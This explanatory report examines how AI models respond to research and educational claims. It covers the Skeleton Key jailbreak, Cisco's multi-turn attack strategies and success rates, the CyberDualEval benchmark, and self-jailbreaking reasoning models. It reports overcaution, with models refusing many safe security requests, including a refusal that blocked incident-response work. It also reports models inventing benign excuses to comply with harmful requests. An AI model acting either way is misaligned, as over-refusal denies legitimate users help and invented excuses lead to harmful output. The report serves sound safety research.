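These tests covered five multi-turn strategies, not Skeleton Key alone. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) lists them as role play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting a task into pieces, and gradual escalation in the style of Crescendo. Reframing after a refusal is probably the closest to Skeleton Key, since Microsoft's example of Skeleton Key also begins with a refusal. Across all the models, role play was the most successful strategy, at 29.9%, and Crescendo the least, at 20.0%.

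A low attack success rate on single prompts did not reliably predict a low rate over several turns. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns than on single prompts, which is a reason not to attribute the gap between the two settings to conversation length alone. Conley and Chang also used different attacks in the two settings. They chose many of the prompts because those prompts were likely to succeed, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get prohibited answers.

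Cisco's margins of error for the multi-turn figures are also probably too narrow, because it calculated them from the number of attacks. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. This matters for close rankings but not for a gap as large as the one between Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5.

Cisco tested the models without system prompts or content filters, so its results show what an attacker may get when Microsoft's recommended layers are missing, but not how many of the attacks those layers would have stopped. Conley and Chang nevertheless conclude, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE, that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". That agrees with Microsoft's 2024 advice, although both companies sell this kind of protection.

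## How models of 2025 and 2026 treat research and educational claims

Skeleton Key relied on a claim of a research or educational setting, which honest users also make. Security courses set assignments on attacking software, companies hire testers to break into their own systems, and both students and testers mention this when they ask a model for help. Someone planning a real attack can type the same thing, and neither a model nor a filter can check whether it is true. A developer therefore risks either letting the claim unlock harmful answers or refusing people who are telling the truth.

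The second mistake can do damage. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was responding to a break-in when its main cloud model refused to analyze forensic data from the attack, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) add in *CyberDualEval* that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which it could host itself.

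### Safe and risky security requests

CyberDualEval is a benchmark for dual-use requests in cybersecurity, meaning requests whose answer could serve either legitimate work or harm. It has 430 tasks, each about a known flaw in a piece of software. Saebo and colleagues made three requests per task, each in a fresh session:

- **Security analysis:** find a flaw in the code and explain it.
- **Proof of concept:** produce a minimal demonstration that a described flaw is real, such as an input that crashes the program.
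- **Exploit:** use the flaw to do what an attacker would want, such as running code on someone's server.

They counted every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. A proof of concept can be either, because some only crash a program while others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that left an attacker less work to do. The 157 requests with scores of 1 or 2 counted as safe and the other 273 as risky, for a total of 587 safe and 703 risky requests.

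The scores seem to reflect danger. Without help, two open-weight models built working exploits for 15 and 21 of the 27 tasks tested at level 4. When Saebo and colleagues gave them the proof of concept first, both succeeded on 26. But the line between safe and risky is a matter of judgment. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though their scores fell on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time.

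The instructions told the experts to ignore any stated purpose, such as research or authorized testing. By this standard, a model should refuse to write an exploit even for a professional tester with the owner's permission.

Five of the seven closed models in the study refused every risky request: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests, including every harmless proof of concept. GPT-6 Astra did best. Beyond the proofs of concept, it refused only five analysis requests, but a fixed rule of allowing all analysis and refusing everything else would have scored slightly higher. Its perfect record on risky requests is therefore no evidence that it could tell a dangerous proof of concept from a harmless one. Opus 5.5 refused the largest share of safe requests, and its figures imply that it refused about half of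 the analysis requests.

The other two closed models answered some risky requests and were poor at choosing which to refuse. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the low-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused more of the high-risk ones, but the rates were only 13% for high-risk and 4% for low-risk. The three open-weight models refused almost nothing and completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check.

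The providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. When Anthropic's filter stops a request to Opus 5.5, the service can pass it to an older model. Saebo and colleagues counted these handoffs as refusals, though some of the users might still have received an answer. In 12 cases, the refusal came after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace.

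### What a stated purpose changed

Saebo and colleagues then tested whether a stated purpose made a difference. Using 50 of the tasks and five of the models, they put one of four contexts before each request. The educational context mentioned coursework, the defensive context mentioned a company's own security team, and the penetration test context mentioned an authorized job for a client. In the benchmark context, they told the model that it was taking a test and should do its best. The paper describes the four contexts as realistic in one place and as "prefix jailbreaks" in another.

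GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed with any of the four contexts. DeepSeek's result means little because the model refuses almost nothing, so a claim can't reduce its refusals much. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is more informative because the model had refused every risky request in the main test.

The educational claim lowered Opus 5.5's correct compliance, the share of safe requests it accepted, from 53.4% to 37.0%. Given the makeup of the 50 tasks, that is a drop from 39 to 27 out of 73 requests. It still refused every risky request. An honest student would therefore have got more help by not mentioning the course. The other contexts also lowered correct compliance, though the smallest drop was to 50.7%, a loss of two requests.

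By contrast, the educational claim worked as a jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Terra. It reduced the model's correct refusals from 54.5% to 20.8% of risky requests (from 42 to 16 out of 77), while correct compliance stayed the same. The other contexts also reduced correct refusals, though in one case only to 50.6%.

The researchers ran each test once, so a difference of two requests could easily be chance, but differences of 12 and 26 are less likely to be. The researchers did not investigate why the claim made Opus 5.5 stricter, but the most likely reason is its filter, which produced all but five of the model's refusals in the main test and may have flagged mentions of coursework.

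These results don't test Skeleton Key, because the research claim came with a single task and no request to update the model's behavior. The claim was also plausible, since the model really was working on code in an isolated test environment. GPT-5.6 Terra's result shows that a research framing alone can affect a model's behavior. GPT-6.1 Sol stayed steady here but might not resist the full technique.

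### Claims that still worked

Evidence from real misuse looks less reassuring than the refusal rates of the strictest models. In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported that in AI logs malicious users had accidentally exposed, an unverified claim of permission or ownership was often enough to get help. The models were mostly closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos gives no success rate, and one is hard to estimate from the logs because people whose claims failed may well have left fewer of them.

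A red-team report from May 2026 found that Skeleton Key's framing still worked on Meta's Llama Scout, almost two years after Microsoft disclosed the jailbreak.

Cisco Talos describes a case in which a man building a bulk-mail system said that the people on his lists were former users of his own site. The model dropped its objections and then supplied its own explanation for the lists' suspicious names, even though the data contradicted that explanation.

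### When the model supplies the excuse

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found the same behavior in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested open-weight chat models that had been further trained on subjects such as mathematics or code, giving each one 313 clearly harmful requests without any jailbreak. The original chat models answered fewer than 5% of these requests, but the reasoning versions answered 60% to 95%.

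In 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, the reasoning included at least one sentence that made an excuse for complying. Often the excuse was a benign purpose that the user had not stated, such as that a person asking for help with stealing card details might be a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Other excuses were education, research, fiction or curiosity.

The models could still recognize a harmful request. When Yong and Bach asked them directly, they labeled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe. The 1,000 examples used to train one model, s1.1, contained none of the common phrases, so that model, at least, had not copied its excuses from its new training material.

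To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach paused the reasoning at an excuse in 102 cases and had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, keeping everything before it the same. They then compared two measurements of the model's internal activity, one associated with complying and one with judging a request harmful. The excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the rewritten sentence barely changed either. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

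This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues or Microsoft had offered that a harmless-sounding purpose can itself weaken a refusal. But the model made these excuses in its own reasoning, and the same sentence might have less effect in a user's message. Yong and Bach do report that such sentences can jailbreak other models. They studied only fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

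As a remedy, the researchers retrained a version of s1.1 from its original chat model and mixed in examples of reasoning about whether a request breaks an AI company's usage policies. Fifty such examples, added to the 1,000 ordinary ones, were enough to make it refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on science and mathematics tests. About 37% of the new model's safe answers still came after reasoning that contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway.

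Refusing was the right response to every request in these tests. A security student's request is rarely that clear-cut, and a model that guesses the purpose is benign will sometimes be right.

### Judging the answer

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with "safe-completions", a training method based more on the safety of the answer than on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate why intent is hard to judge with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing a holiday show, doing a research project for school or building a bomb.

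With the new method, the model can give as much help as is safe no matter who is asking. For many dual-use questions, that means a general explanation without the details that would help someone cause harm. Training reduces the reward for answers that break the safety policy, with larger reductions for serious violations. Safe answers get more reward the more helpful they are, and a refusal can also get reward if it offers a useful alternative. OpenAI says this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training, especially on dual-use subjects.

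A research framing should have less effect on a model trained this way, because the claim doesn't change what the answer contains. But researchers whose claim is true and who need the details get the same general explanation as everyone else.

Deciding which details are too dangerous is also difficult, even for specialists, as the disagreements among CyberDualEval's experts show. Yuan and colleagues name cybersecurity as one of the fields where a choice between full compliance and refusal works badly, since a high-level answer is often safe. Such an answer helps with questions about how an attack works, but much less when the user wants a working exploit, because an authorized tester and a criminal need the same code.

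### Checking the user outside the conversation

The alternative is to find out who the user is before the conversation starts. Anthropic does this with its most capable model of November 2026, which it offers in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company does this because the model's abilities in both fields could be used for good or for harm.

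Security professionals apply for access through a scheme with three levels, which also covers some of Anthropic's other models. The details below come from the company's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
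| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

At these levels, applicants must support their claims with evidence. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm needs proof such as a recognized accreditation or public credit for recently discovering a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

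A passport confirms a user's identity but not their reason for asking a particular question, so approved users are still monitored. Mythos requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. Anthropic also bans certain activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent.

Honest users give up privacy and time to apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It warns that its filters may still block some permitted work after approval.

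People who never apply can also trigger the filters on the public version. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that when an earlier model, Fable 5, came out in June 2026, asking it "What is protein?" was enough to switch the user to a less capable model. The question soon got a normal answer.

Verification also suits professionals better than students. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access, which it intends for testing firms and in-house teams that mainly do offensive security work. A university can apply as an organization, but a student with a genuine assignment to write an exploit has no obvious way to qualify alone.
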